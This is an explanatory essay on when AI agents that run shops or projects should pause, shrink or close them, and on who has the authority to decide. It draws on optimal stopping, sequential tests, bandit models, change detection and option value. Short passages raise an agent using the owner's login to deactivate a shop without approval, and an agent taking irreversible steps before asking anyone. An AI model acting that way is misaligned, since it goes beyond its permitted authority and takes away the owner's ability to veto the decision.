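# When AI agents should wind down an enterprise, and who should decide

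## What it means to wind something down

Winding down an enterprise means taking the steps that end it, such as freezing spending, dismissing staff, selling assets, deleting records and dissolving the company. An enterprise, in the broad sense, is any continuing undertaking that uses resources in the hope of a later return, for example a shop, a research project or a long software task. Owners and managers have always had to wind enterprises down. AI agents, software systems that act through tools such as email, payment cards and databases, now run some enterprises from day to day, and they will sometimes see reasons to end them.

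Whether it is right to end an enterprise is a separate question from who may decide to end it. An agent may judge correctly that a shop has no future and still have no authority to close it. An owner who does have the authority may close a shop that was about to succeed.

### Pausing, shrinking and ending

People often say "shut it down" when they could mean pausing, shrinking or ending an enterprise. Pausing stops the enterprise but lets it resume easily. Shrinking keeps it running with fewer staff, fewer products or a smaller budget. Ending it means that nothing is left to resume.

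Official statistics use nearly the same categories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) tracks American workplaces through their payroll records. A "contraction" is a workplace that still has employees, but fewer than a quarter earlier. A "closing" is one whose employment has dropped to zero, which may be only for a season, and a "death" is a closing after which employment stays at zero for four quarters in a row. In the second quarter of 2025, contractions accounted for 6.3 million lost private-sector jobs, about four fifths of the total. Closings accounted for 1.5 million and deaths for 923,000. The bureau seasonally adjusts the figures for closings and deaths separately, so the difference between them only roughly measures the jobs lost in closings that proved temporary.

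A permanent closing and a temporary one look the same on the day they happen, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics waits three quarters to see whether the business reopens before counting the closing as a business death.

Whether a step shrinks an enterprise or ends it also depends on where one draws the enterprise's boundary. If a chain closes one of its five shops, the chain has shrunk, but for an agent that runs only that shop, the whole enterprise has ended.

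### The steps of a wind-down

Steps vary in how easily they can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a scale for grading the actions of AI agents by how reversible they are. Under this scale, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if a full record of it exists, the actor can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Where exact restoration fails, compensation may still work if a further action can reach an acceptable equivalent with bounded and knowable effort or expense. Changes that only other people or open-ended effort can repair rank lower, and changes that nobody can repair rank lowest.

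Freezing spending meets all three requirements on the first day. The old budget is on file, whoever froze it can release it, and suppliers haven't noticed anything. This changes once a bill falls due. A missed rent payment or a lapsed licence involves an outsider, and restoring the earlier state then depends on that outsider's goodwill.

Refusing new orders is the next step, and it can be cheap for an online shop. *Pausing your store*, from the shop-hosting company Shopify, describes a plan that lets customers look at products but not buy them. The owner keeps access, pays a reduced fee and can reopen at any time by choosing a new subscription. A paused shop loses sales, and it also loses information, because it cannot receive the order that would show that customers exist. Full deactivation goes further, though Shopify guarantees the shop's data for two years, and within that time the owner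 can reopen without rebuilding. But deactivation removes all apps, the shop's own web domains need reconnecting, and Shopify gives no refund.

How long an enterprise has to reverse the cancellation of a contract can depend on how the other party reacts. The New York State Senate's *Retraction of Anticipatory Repudiation*, a section of the state's commercial code, allows a party that has announced it will not perform a sales contract to take the announcement back until its next performance is due. It must also give any assurance that the other side justifiably demands. The right ends earlier if the other side has cancelled, materially changed its position or indicated that it considers the matter final. A shop that cancels a stock order on Monday might therefore have a month to change its mind, or only until Tuesday if the supplier commits the goods to someone else that day.

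An employer cannot reverse a dismissal alone. It can offer the job again, but the worker has to accept, and each week makes it more likely that a good worker has found another job. There is no fixed period in which the worker will remain available, and no amount of pay guarantees a return. The employer must also pay any final wages owed, as the IRS, the US tax authority, reminds closing businesses.

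*Close or sell your business*, the US Small Business Administration's guide for small firms, advises owners to reconsider closing before they sell their assets. A qualified appraiser first determines the liquidation value, which is what the assets would bring if the enterprise closed now, and the owner uses it to estimate the proceeds. After the sale, reversing the decision means buying the assets back at whatever price the new owner asks, or finding replacements. Some assets, such as a lease in a good location or a customer list, may be hard to replace.

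Deleting records can take a single command, and it is permanent if there is no copy. Once a shop's data is deleted, Shopify cannot reactivate the shop, even if the two years have not run out. An agent can recover deleted records if a complete backup was made beforehand and the agent has the right to restore it. In many cases, deletion would also be unlawful. The IRS, for example, requires businesses to keep employment tax records for at least four years. For business records more generally, the Small Business Administration cites common guidelines of three to seven years.

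Dissolving the company is the most formal step. In Delaware, a US state where many companies incorporate, the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* normally requires a resolution by a majority of the whole board and then a vote by the holders of a majority of the voting stock. The company continues to exist for three years, but only to settle its affairs. It can sue, pay its debts and distribute what is left, but it cannot carry on its old business. The Delaware Code's *Renewal, Revival, Extension and Restoration of Certificate of Incorporation or Charter* allows the board and the holders of a majority of the stock to revoke the dissolution within those three years. The company must then pay the franchise taxes it would have owed in the meantime, and it must take a new name if another company has adopted the old one.

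A step's formality is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to reverse. Dissolution takes two votes and a filing, and can legally be reversed for three years. A deleted database has no comparable protection. Revoking a dissolution also doesn't bring back the staff, stock or customers, so a company may recover its legal existence long after it has lost the means to trade. An agent that sees only the final, legal step as "closing the company" will have taken several irreversible steps before it asks anyone.

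### Stopping too early and stopping too late

An agent can err by making a false stop, which ends something worth continuing, or a late stop, which comes after the point when ending would have been better. The two are easy to define in hindsight but can look identical when the decision has to be made, especially when feedback is sparse, meaning that evidence of success or failure is rare.

Suppose an agent runs a shop that costs $1,000 a week to keep open. If there is a market for its goods, orders arrive at random, one every ten weeks on average, and each brings in $30,000 after the cost of filling it but before the weekly $1,000. If there is no market, no orders ever come. At the start, the two cases are equally likely. While it stays open, the shop makes an average profit of $2,000 a week if there is a market and loses $1,000 a week if there isn't.

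The shop is a simple case of a model that Keller, Rady and Cripps analysed in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2005). A bandit is a slot machine, here with two arms. One arm pays a known, steady amount. The other is risky, paying lump sums at random times if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Keeping the shop open corresponds to the risky arm. Closing it corresponds to the steady arm, whose payment is the $1,000 a week that the owner no longer spends. A single order would prove that the shop has a market, since none could come without one, while each week without an order only makes a market slightly less likely.

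Now imagine 200 such shops, of which 100 have a market. The chance that a shop with a market goes ten weeks without an order is 1/*e*, or about 37 percent. After ten weeks, about 37 of those shops have sold nothing, and neither have any of the 100 without a market. That leaves about 137 agents with the same empty order book, so none of them can tell from it whether its shop has a market. If they all close, about 37 make a false stop, and if they all carry on, 100 keep losing $1,000 a week.

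One can calculate how long to hold out after specifying either how long the market would last or how heavily to discount later income. But Keller and colleagues note that even someone who follows the optimal policy will sometimes abandon a risky arm that was in fact good. We therefore can't judge a decision by its outcome alone, whether that outcome is such a false stop or a lucky order in week 40.

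Stopping an enterprise too late is easier to notice than stopping one that should have continued. Bills pile up when an enterprise stops too late, while stopping one by mistake usually leaves no evidence, because a closed shop never receives the orders that would have shown it should have stayed open. Anyone who learns only from visible failures will probably worry too much about stopping late and too little about stopping by mistake.

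### What is spent, what is still open and who decides

After ten weeks without customers, the shop has spent $10,000. Whatever part of that money the owner cannot recover, whether or not the shop closes, is a sunk cost and should not affect the decision. The lack of customers should affect it considerably, because it is evidence about the market. The sunk cost and the evidence are easy to confuse because they grow together. Escalation of commitment is the error of putting more into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it or chosen it. Not all past spending is sunk, however. The resale price of the shop's fittings is part of its liquidation value, which the owner should consider because staying open means giving it up.

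Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Real options theory in strategic management* defines an option as a right, without an obligation, to take a specified action later at a specified cost. The reduced fee for a paused online shop buys a similar right, to reopen the shop. Being able to quit is also an option. In the model of Keller and colleagues, the value of an uncertain venture is what it would earn if one had to stick with it forever, plus the value of being able to quit. Being able to stop later is therefore a reason to continue today, just as being able to restart is a reason not to dread stopping. Both reasons weaken as stopping or continuing becomes harder to reverse.

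A principal is the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts. It can be hard to say who that is. According to the Small Business Administration, a sole proprietor can decide alone to close a business, but partners need one another's agreement. In a Delaware corporation, the board and the stockholders must normally both approve dissolution. Under the Delaware Code, however, the dissolution resolution may let the board abandon the plan by itself, even after the stockholders have approved it.

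Sign-off means that an authorised person must approve an action before it happens. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the AI manager of a San Francisco shop recommended dismissing a worker in 2026, people at the company behind the experiment reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A password is a weaker safeguard. Shopify lets only the logged-in owner deactivate a shop, but an agent with the owner's login details could do so without anyone's approval.

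### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical models can identify the right time to stop an enterprise only if someone has already specified its odds and payoffs. Experiments on sunk costs, with people and with language models, vary past spending while keeping the prospects the same. They can therefore isolate the error of letting past spending influence the decision, though the choices are often hypothetical.

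Researchers can let every run of an agent task finish and then see which early stops would have been mistakes, which is rarely possible with businesses. *StopLoss* (2026) trains a monitor on completed runs and stops a new run when its failure score crosses a calibrated threshold. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), a study of software-repair tasks, caps the share of otherwise successful runs that the monitor aborts and, within that limit, tries to catch as many failing runs as possible. However, an aborted run can be restarted more easily than a shop that has dismissed its staff.

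Researchers can run a simulated company from start to finish many times, but they write its rules, which may be easier or harsher than a real market. Closures, dismissals and deletions by deployed agents involve real money and workers, but there are few cases, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Tests of reversibility checks and human approval measure whether a system flags irreversible steps and whether the people asked to approve them catch the bad ones. Statutes, contracts and platform rules are evidence about who has authority. They can show that a vote to dissolve a company was valid, but not whether the company had a future.

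## When to stop on sparse evidence

An agent that runs a shop can close it now, or keep it open for another week and then face the same choice again. The theory of optimal stopping treats the whole series of choices as one problem. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) gave this problem a general form in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*. At each stage, the decision-maker either pays to collect more information or stops and takes a definite action, which brings a loss if it is wrong.

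### The stopping recursion

The value of an enterprise today is the larger of two amounts. One is what stopping now would bring. The other is the expected value of the enterprise a week from now, less the cost of running it for that week:

V(today) = max{ payoff from stopping, −cost + E[V(next week)] }

Here E is the probability-weighted average over everything that could happen during the week. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, we solve it by working backwards from the final date, if there is one. On that date stopping is the only choice left, so V equals the payoff from stopping. That gives the value of continuing at the previous decision, and so on back to the present.

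Whether an agent should stop depends on how long it would have to profit from a success, as well as on its evidence that one is likely. The shop in the earlier example costs $1,000 a week and, if it has a market, gets a $30,000 order every ten weeks on average. If the agent puts the chance of a market at 25 percent, the chance of an order in the next week is about 2.5 percent. When the lease ends in a week, that chance is worth $750 on average, less than the week's cost, so the agent should close. When the lease has a year to run, an order would also prove that there is a market, and each of the remaining 51 weeks would then bring an average profit of $2,000. An order this week would therefore be worth $132,000, and a 2.5 percent chance of it is worth $3,300, so the agent should stay open. The two choices are equally good when six weeks of the lease remain.

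*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) applies the recursion to language models that revise their own code. After each revision, a test suite scored the code for correctness, speed and memory use, and the system kept the best version so far. Three models went through ten revisions on each of 50 programming tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four revisions, while the cost grew roughly linearly. When gains shrink as the score rises, the recursion reduces to a single threshold, and the model should stop as soon as its score reaches it. On 50 other tasks, this rule balanced quality and cost better than either stopping after a fixed number of revisions or following an adaptive rule from earlier work.

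Deciding when to stop revising the code is easier than deciding when to close the shop, because every revision gets a score and the best version is kept after stopping. Most weeks provide no new evidence about the shop, and closing it gives up whatever it might have earned.

### Wald's two error limits

The recursion requires a value for every outcome, but the statistician Abraham Wald found a way to decide when to stop that requires only two limits on error. Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, traces the work to a question that Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered as wartime analysts at Columbia University. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, describes a plan in which the investigator decides what risks of a wrong choice to accept and collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose.

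*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) bases the test on a likelihood ratio. For the shop, this is the probability of the whole order record if there is a market, divided by its probability if there is none. The agent updates the ratio every week and stops testing when the ratio leaves a set band. If the agent closes the shop when the ratio falls to a lower limit of 0.05, the chance of closing a shop that has a market is at most 5 percent. This is because every record that leads to closing is at most one twentieth as probable with a market as without one, and the probabilities of all such records without a market add up to at most 1. The 5 percent limit therefore holds however often the agent checks.

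After t weeks without an order, the shop's ratio is e^(−λt), where λ is the order rate of a shop with a market, here 0.1 a week. The ratio falls to 0.05 after about 30 weeks, so limiting false stops to 5 percent means waiting that long for a first order. A single order would show that the shop has a market.

Both limits matter when even a poor shop occasionally sells something. Suppose a poor shop gets an order every 40 weeks on average, and the resulting $750 a week doesn't cover its costs. Each order now multiplies the ratio by four, and each week without an order multiplies it by about 0.93. With limits of 0.05 and 20, an agent that sees no orders closes the shop after 40 weeks, and any order before then delays closing by about 18 weeks. Three orders in the first 15 weeks are enough for the agent to accept that the shop is good.

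In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error chances as low or lower needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) notes that the result holds if the observations are independent and follow the same distribution throughout. It also describes the mathematician Gary Lorden's extension to three or more hypotheses, which would suit an owner who wants to know whether a market is strong, weak or nonexistent. Lorden's test stops when the evidence favors one hypothesis over each of the others by a set margin, and it is very nearly optimal when the permitted error chances are small.

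Wald's limits don't take money into account, however. Someone has to choose the 5 percent, and the resulting wait is 30 weeks whether an order is worth $30,000 or $3 million.

### How long the shop should wait

The exponential bandit, the model of Keller and colleagues, puts the money back in. Let p₀ be the agent's initial belief that there is a market, here one half. By Bayes' rule, the belief after t weeks without an order is

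p = p₀·e^(−λt) / (p₀·e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀)

It falls to 27 percent after ten weeks and to 12 percent after twenty.

An agent that considers only the current week compares that week's cost, c, with its expected income, pλh, where h is the income from one order. It quits when p falls below c/(λh), which is 1,000/3,000, or one third. The belief reaches that level after about seven weeks.

This rule leaves out what an order would reveal. Suppose the agent discounts future income at a rate r of 1 percent a week. A shop that certainly has a market earns λh − c, or $2,000 a week on average, and that stream is worth (λh − c)/r, or $200,000 today. The first order therefore brings $30,000 in cash and a proven business worth $200,000. Staying open a little longer is worth its cost as long as

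pλ·[h + (λh − c)/r] ≥ c

At the cut-off, p∗, the two sides are equal. Writing μ for r/λ and solving for p gives

p∗ = μc / ((μ + 1)(λh − c) + μc)

With these numbers, p∗ is 1,000/23,000, or about 4.3 percent. The belief falls to that level after about 31 weeks. The whole gap between seven and 31 weeks comes from valuing an order at $230,000 instead of $30,000.

Comparing stopping now with continuing for one more moment is enough to solve a problem about the whole future, because silence can only lower the belief. If closing is right today, it will still be right after another silent day, so the agent never needs to plan for changing its mind after more silence. Keller and colleagues reach the same cut-off by solving a differential equation for the value of the shop, with no jump or kink allowed where it meets the value of quitting.

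A discount rate of 1 percent a week compounds to about 68 percent a year, which is high if it reflects only interest. But it can also cover the risk that the business ends for a reason unrelated to demand, such as losing its lease. At 0.2 percent a week, or about 11 percent a year, a proven shop is worth $1 million, the cut-off drops to just under 1 percent, and the agent should wait about 46 weeks. In this model, how long the agent should wait therefore depends heavily on how long a success would last.

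The table below compares several rules at 1 percent a week. "False stops" shows what share of the shops with a market each rule closes. The last column is the average discounted profit per shop, including shops without a market.

| Rule | Weeks without a first order before closing | False stops | Average value per shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look only at the present | 7 | 50% | $50,000 |
| Close after ten weeks | 10 | 37% | $62,000 |
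| Limit false stops to 5% | 30 | 5% | $83,400 |
| Count what an order would reveal | 31 | 4.5% | $83,400 |
| Close after a year | 52 | 0.6% | $79,400 |
| Never close | – | 0% | $50,000 |

An agent that looks only at the present does no better than one that never closes, because it closes at a belief of one third, where staying open forever has an expected value of exactly zero, the same as closing. Any wait between 20 weeks and a year comes within about 5 percent of the best result in the table, and closing at 20 weeks yields about $79,900. An agent that closes at ten weeks gives up a quarter of the value.

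The close match between the 5 percent limit and the best rule depends on the numbers in this example. At 0.2 percent a week, the best rule closes only about 1 percent of the shops that have a market, and an agent with a 5 percent limit would stop 16 weeks too early.

Several agents may also test the same market at once, for example in five shops of one chain that sell the same new product in different cities. An order in any shop is good news for all of them. Keller and colleagues show that N shops run for their joint benefit should stop at a lower belief than a single shop would, with μ + N in place of μ + 1 in the formula. For five shops at 1 percent a week, that means about 46 shop-weeks without an order, or a little over nine weeks per shop. If each agent cares only about its own shop, it gains by leaving the testing to the others. In the model's symmetric equilibrium, where all agents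 follow the same strategy, the shops together gather only as much evidence as one shop would alone, 31 shop-weeks. An owner of several shops therefore has a reason to set one stopping rule for all of them, based on their combined records, instead of leaving the decision to each agent.

### A fair price for quitting

So far, closing has brought the owner nothing except an end to the weekly cost. Suppose instead that someone offers the agent a lump sum to close, and the offer stays open. The agent should accept now if the sum is large, and otherwise carry on and perhaps accept later. The Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins, is the sum at which accepting now and carrying on are equally good. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023) describes it as "the equitable surrender value", the smallest sum that would make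 someone leave at once.

For the shop at 1 percent a week, the index starts at $175,000. It falls to about $141,000 after ten weeks without an order and $79,000 after twenty, and it reaches zero at week 31, when the agent would close even without a payment. The starting figure is more than twice the shop's average value of $83,400 because the offer stays open. The agent can test the market and still take the money if no order comes, so it should accept immediately only if the sum is close to what a proven shop is worth. If the offer expires today, the agent should accept anything above $83,400.

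A shop's liquidation value is an offer of this kind if it holds steady. If the owner could sell the fittings for $20,000 at any time, the agent should close when the index falls to $20,000, which happens after 28 silent weeks instead of 31.

The index is most useful when an agent has to choose among several projects. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains it with boxes that hold unknown prizes. The player can open any number of boxes, at a cost of 1 each, but keeps only one prize. One box is already open and holds a prize of 10. The first closed box is equally likely to hold 14 or nothing. The second has a one in five chance of holding 18 and otherwise holds nothing. If the player could open only one more box, the first would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. Because the player can open both, it is better to start with the second, for an average result of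 11.4 after costs, against 11.3.

With the index, the player can find this order without working through every sequence. A box's index is the sure prize g at which the expected gain from opening the box equals the cost of opening it. For the first box, ½(14 − g) = 1, so g = 12. For the second, ⅕(18 − g) = 1, so g = 13. The player opens the box with the higher index first and stops when the best prize in hand exceeds every remaining index. Looking only one step ahead loses the player little here, but Scully and Terenin point to other cases where the loss grows without limit.

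Choosing the project with the highest index is provably optimal if the projects are independent and each one stays exactly as it was while the agent works on another. These conditions describe a folder of research ideas reasonably well. They fit shops less well, because a shop loses staff and customers while idle, and two shops in the same town are likely to succeed or fail together.

### When a sound business turns bad

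In the exponential bandit, the agent never has a reason to close once the first order arrives. But real markets can disappear, and the agent then has to solve a change detection problem, in which a process runs normally until some unknown date and the agent tries to notice the change soon without raising too many false alarms.

The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain, it keeps a running score W that starts at zero and changes with each new observation:

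W(now) = max{ 0, W(before) + ℓ }

Here ℓ is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the new observation after a change divided by its probability before one. While the business is sound, the score tends to drift down, but it cannot fall below zero. Without this floor, five good years could lower the score so far that a bad sixth year would go unnoticed. After a change, the score tends to rise, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold.

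Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with data whose average shifts from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. The standard deviation is 1, so the shift is too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the alarm sounds 60 observations after the shift, but lowering the threshold to 1 causes a false alarm at observation 112. A delay of 60 observations is one second for a sensor that reports 60 times a second, but two months for a business that takes one reading a day.

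For a shop whose market may vanish completely, each week without an order adds 0.1 to the score and each order resets it to zero, so the rule just counts the weeks since the last order. A shop that still has a market has a 5 percent chance of going 30 weeks without an order after any given sale, but it makes about five sales a year and runs that risk after each one. On average, it would hit the 30-week limit after 191 weeks, less than four years. An owner who wants a false alarm no more than once in ten years has to wait about 40 weeks after the last order. Each doubling of the time between false alarms adds only about seven weeks to the wait. But if the market vanishes right after a sale, waiting 40 weeks costs $40,000.

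A partial decline is harder to notice. If orders fall from one every ten weeks to one every 40, the orders that still arrive lower the score. Detection then takes about two and a half times as long as when orders stop entirely, under Xie and colleagues' approximation for very rare false alarms. The agent must also specify in advance what kind of decline to look for. *Adaptive Poisson disorder problem* relaxes this requirement by giving the new arrival rate a probability distribution instead of a known value.

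According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Lorden showed that CUSUM is nearly optimal when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides later showed that it is exactly optimal. Both measured the detection delay for the worst possible date of the change and the worst possible record before it.

An alarm is evidence that the order rate has changed, but that alone doesn't mean the shop should close. A shop whose orders have fallen by a fifth may still be profitable. The agent has to put the new rate into the stopping recursion to determine whether to close.

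### When the assumptions are wrong

The 31-week answer assumes a prior of one half, a rate of one order every ten weeks, and a market that either exists or doesn't. An agent could be wrong about any of these.

Errors in the prior do limited harm, because the right waiting time depends on the initial odds only through their logarithm. If only one new shop in five has a market, the agent should close after 17 silent weeks. Waiting 31 weeks instead lowers the average value of a shop from about $21,300 to $17,400. If four in five have a market, the agent should wait 45 weeks, and closing at 31 lowers the average value by less than 2 percent.

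A wrong estimate of the order rate is more serious, and correcting it can mean waiting longer or closing sooner. Suppose orders in a real market come every 20 weeks instead of every ten. An agent that closes after 31 silent weeks then shuts 21 percent of the good shops, those that have a market, instead of the 4.5 percent it expected. If the orders are also twice as large, a good shop is as profitable as before and the agent should wait about 50 weeks. If they are the same size, a good shop earns only $500 a week and the agent should give up after 22 weeks, even though it will close many more good shops by mistake. Sparse feedback is a reason to wait longer only when the eventual profits are large enough to cover the losses from waiting.

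The agent can't correct its estimate of the order rate from the shop's own record, since there are no orders to count, but it can account for its uncertainty about the rate. If it considers rates of one order in ten weeks and one in 20 equally likely for a shop with a market, the probability it assigns to the shop having a market after 31 weeks without an order is about 11 percent instead of 4.3 percent.

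The most expensive mistake in this example is to treat one order as proof that the shop is good, as an agent using the exponential bandit does. *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, by Keller and Rady, instead assumes that the arrival rate is either high or low, so even a poor project can pay now and then. The poor shop from earlier, which averages one stray order every 40 weeks and a loss of $250 a week, has a 54 percent chance of receiving at least one order in its first 31 weeks. An agent that took that order as proof would keep more than half of such shops open for good, because no later silence could lower a belief of 100 percent. An agent should therefore never give zero probability to a stray order from a poor shop, even if it thinks one very unlikely.

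Seasons cause the opposite error. A shop that sells Christmas decorations will get few if any orders in March, whether or not it has a market. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020) handles a similar problem in a call centre by letting the normal arrival rate vary over time and looking for a proportional change from it, such as 30 percent more calls than usual for that hour. Similarly, an agent should give little weight to a week without orders if it expected few anyway.

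Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, studied a language model that generates several answers to a question and keeps the best. Each answer takes computation, and the distribution of answer quality for a given question is unknown in advance. The researchers note that no single stopping rule can stay within a fixed distance of the best result for every possible distribution, so they also make an assumption, that the distribution belongs to a known family. Their rule favours continuing, because it stops only when the best answer so far exceeds an optimistic estimate of the ideal threshold. In tests it matched the quality achieved by generating a fixed number of answers, while generating 15 to 35 percent fewer. However, the rule updates its estimate using the score of every answer, and an agent running a shop that gets no response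 has no scores to use.

Greater doubt about the model can justify a longer trial, or no trial at all. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) analyses a person who must bet on one of two urns, one with known odds and one with uncertain odds, and can pay for samples before choosing. As the uncertainty grows, the person should sample for longer, but beyond a certain point they should bet on the urn with known odds without sampling.

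An owner who has run many shops could estimate the prior and the order rate from past results. But if earlier agents closed their shops early, the records leave out every order that would have come later. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) models people who learn from such cut-off records and commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that luck tends to reverse. Their mistaken beliefs affect when they stop, which affects the data they leave for others, so mistaken beliefs and badly timed stops reinforce each other. In the model, subsidizing longer search makes beliefs more accurate in the long run. An owner with many shops could do something similar by keeping a few randomly chosen ones open past the planned date, accepting the extra cost to get better estimates.

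An agent can also run out of cash before it has enough evidence to decide. With $20,000, it has to close after 20 weeks without an order, regardless of the cut-off formula, and about 14 percent of shops that do have a market will close before their first order. A few more will fail later, after one or two sales and another long stretch without orders, bringing the total to about 15 percent.

At week 20, the agent believes there is a 12 percent chance that a market exists. If an order is worth $230,000, another week would cost $1,000 and return about $2,700 on average, so the agent has a good case for asking for more money. It would need another $11,000 to reach week 31, and the owner would still have a large chance of losing all of it. The agent can calculate that chance, but whether the risk is worth taking depends on what else the owner needs the money for.

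## The value of waiting and of asking first

A shop that closes may never reopen, so an agent has a reason to wait before closing one for good. If it waits, it can still close the shop next quarter. The agent also has a reason to ask the principal first, because a veto has little effect once the assets are gone.

### What a quarter's delay can be worth

Suppose an agent could close a shop today and sell its assets for $20,000. A large customer will decide within a quarter whether to sign a contract, and staying open until then costs $5,000. The probability that the customer signs is 0.3, and the shop would then be worth $60,000. If the customer declines, the agent can still sell the assets for $20,000, while continuing to run the shop would be worth −$10,000.

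An agent that thinks it must either close today or run the shop for good will close, because running on is worth only

−5,000 + 0.3 × 60,000 + 0.7 × (−10,000) = $6,000

But the agent can also wait for the answer and close only if the customer declines:

−5,000 + 0.3 × 60,000 + 0.7 × 20,000 = $27,000

Waiting is the best choice, even though the customer will probably decline. Committing to the shop for good is better than closing it only if the chance that the customer signs is above 50 percent, while waiting is better than closing if that chance is above 12.5 percent.

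Two papers from 1974 introduced this reasoning into economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when its value is uncertain. Developed land cannot become wilderness again, but preserved land can still be developed later, so preservation has extra value because it leaves time to learn more. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. An agent that planned this way would make the same mistake with the shop. It would close today because running on after this quarter is worth $11,000 on average, which is less than $20,000.

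Economists call the extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If the agent stayed open for the quarter but had to fix its whole plan today, its best option would be to close afterward, for a total of $15,000. Being able to use the customer's answer raises this to $27,000, so the quasi-option value is $12,000. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes this amount from the value of information in the decision as a whole. For the shop, that value is only $7,000, because the answer raises the best available result from $20,000 to $27,000.

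In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) argued that an irreversible investment should be made only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The same rule works for closures. Here deferring costs $5,000 and the information is worth $12,000, so waiting is better.

The value of waiting depends on how soon the information arrives, if it arrives at all. Suppose the customer has a probability *a* of answering in any given quarter. The agent then waits 1/*a* quarters on average, and waiting is worth $32,000 − $5,000/*a*. If *a* is one half, waiting is worth $22,000, slightly more than closing. If *a* is below about 42 percent, the agent should close now. Waiting has quasi-option value only if the agent can say what it expects to learn and roughly when.

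The argument is also weaker for partial steps, such as shrinking a shop, than for closing it outright. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade income in one period for income in another. An owner who lives month to month on the shop's income could be in this position.

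### Staying open at a loss

It can be sensible to run a shop at a loss, because reopening usually costs money. Suppose a shop loses $1,000 a month during a slump, and each month there is a 10 percent chance that the slump ends. Staying open until it ends costs $10,000 on average. If the owner would want the shop back afterwards, the agent should compare that with the cost of reopening. It should keep the shop open if reopening costs $12,000, but close it and reopen later if reopening costs $8,000.

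Fisher returned to the subject in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), which examines how quasi-option value relates to the option value in newer work on business investment. Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) had applied that newer approach to opening and closing a firm whose product price follows a random walk. It treats an idle firm as an option to start and an active firm as an option to stop. The firm opens when the price rises above an upper trigger and closes when it falls below a lower one. Between the two, it stays open or idle, as it was before.

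Suppose each unit costs $10 to make and sell, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Opening costs $40 per unit of yearly output, and closing costs $20. An owner who expected today's price to last forever would open if it were above $12, which covers the running cost and $2 in interest on the opening cost. Once open, the same owner would close if the price were below $9, because the yearly loss per unit would then exceed the $1 in interest on the closing cost. Dixit showed that when future prices are uncertain, the opening price is higher than $12 and the closing price is lower than $9. In his numerical solutions, the gap between the two was substantial even when the costs of opening and closing were small.

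A formula is available for the extreme case in which closing is free but a closed shop can never reopen. If the price has no upward or downward trend, the shop should close at

P∗ = c·α/(1 + α), where α = ½(√(1 + 8r/σ²) − 1)

Here c is the cost per unit, r the interest rate and σ the yearly volatility of the price. With a cost of $10, interest of 5 percent and volatility of 10 percent, the shop should stay open until the price falls to $7.30, or to $5.37 if volatility is 20 percent. More uncertainty justifies accepting larger losses because the recovery could be larger, and the owner can still limit the damage by closing later.

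Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, noted that real firms stay in business for long periods while absorbing operating losses. His theory shows that they could be right to do so, but it doesn't show that they are, because managers who escalate their commitment to a failing firm would also keep it open. An outsider who sees only that a firm is losing money and still operating can't tell which explanation applies.

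Research projects can call for the opposite behaviour. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models a firm that doesn't know whether its research will succeed or what success would be worth. As in Dixit's model, the firm should be slow to start. But it may be right to abandon the research quickly as profitability declines, sometimes even while the expected profit is still positive. An agent that runs a laboratory therefore can't assume that the rule for a shop applies.

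### When delay is irreversible too

Waiting preserves the option to close later, but the assets may be worth less by then. In the example of the undecided customer, they were still worth $20,000 after a quarter. If their value instead drops by x, waiting is worth $27,000 − 0.7x, since the loss matters only if the customer declines. The agent should close today if x exceeds $10,000, as it easily could for a stock of winter coats in February.

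Staying open can also require an irreversible commitment. The OECD notes that investment costs, like lost benefits, may be irreversible, for example when the money goes into equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. If the landlord won't extend the lease by a quarter and demands $20,000 for a full year, waiting for the customer is worth only $12,000, and closing is better. The agent should compare what can't be recovered after each choice, rather than assume that inaction is the cautious one.

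Pausing is sometimes a cheaper way to wait. Suppose a paused shop costs $1,000 a quarter instead of $5,000, but it impresses the customer less, so the probability of signing falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Pausing is then worth −1,000 + 0.2 × 60,000 + 0.8 × 20,000, or $27,000, the same as staying open.

These calculations cover only the owner's money. If the shop can't pay its debts, waiting may also put creditors' money at risk, and the law may then limit how long the directors can keep trading in the hope of a recovery.

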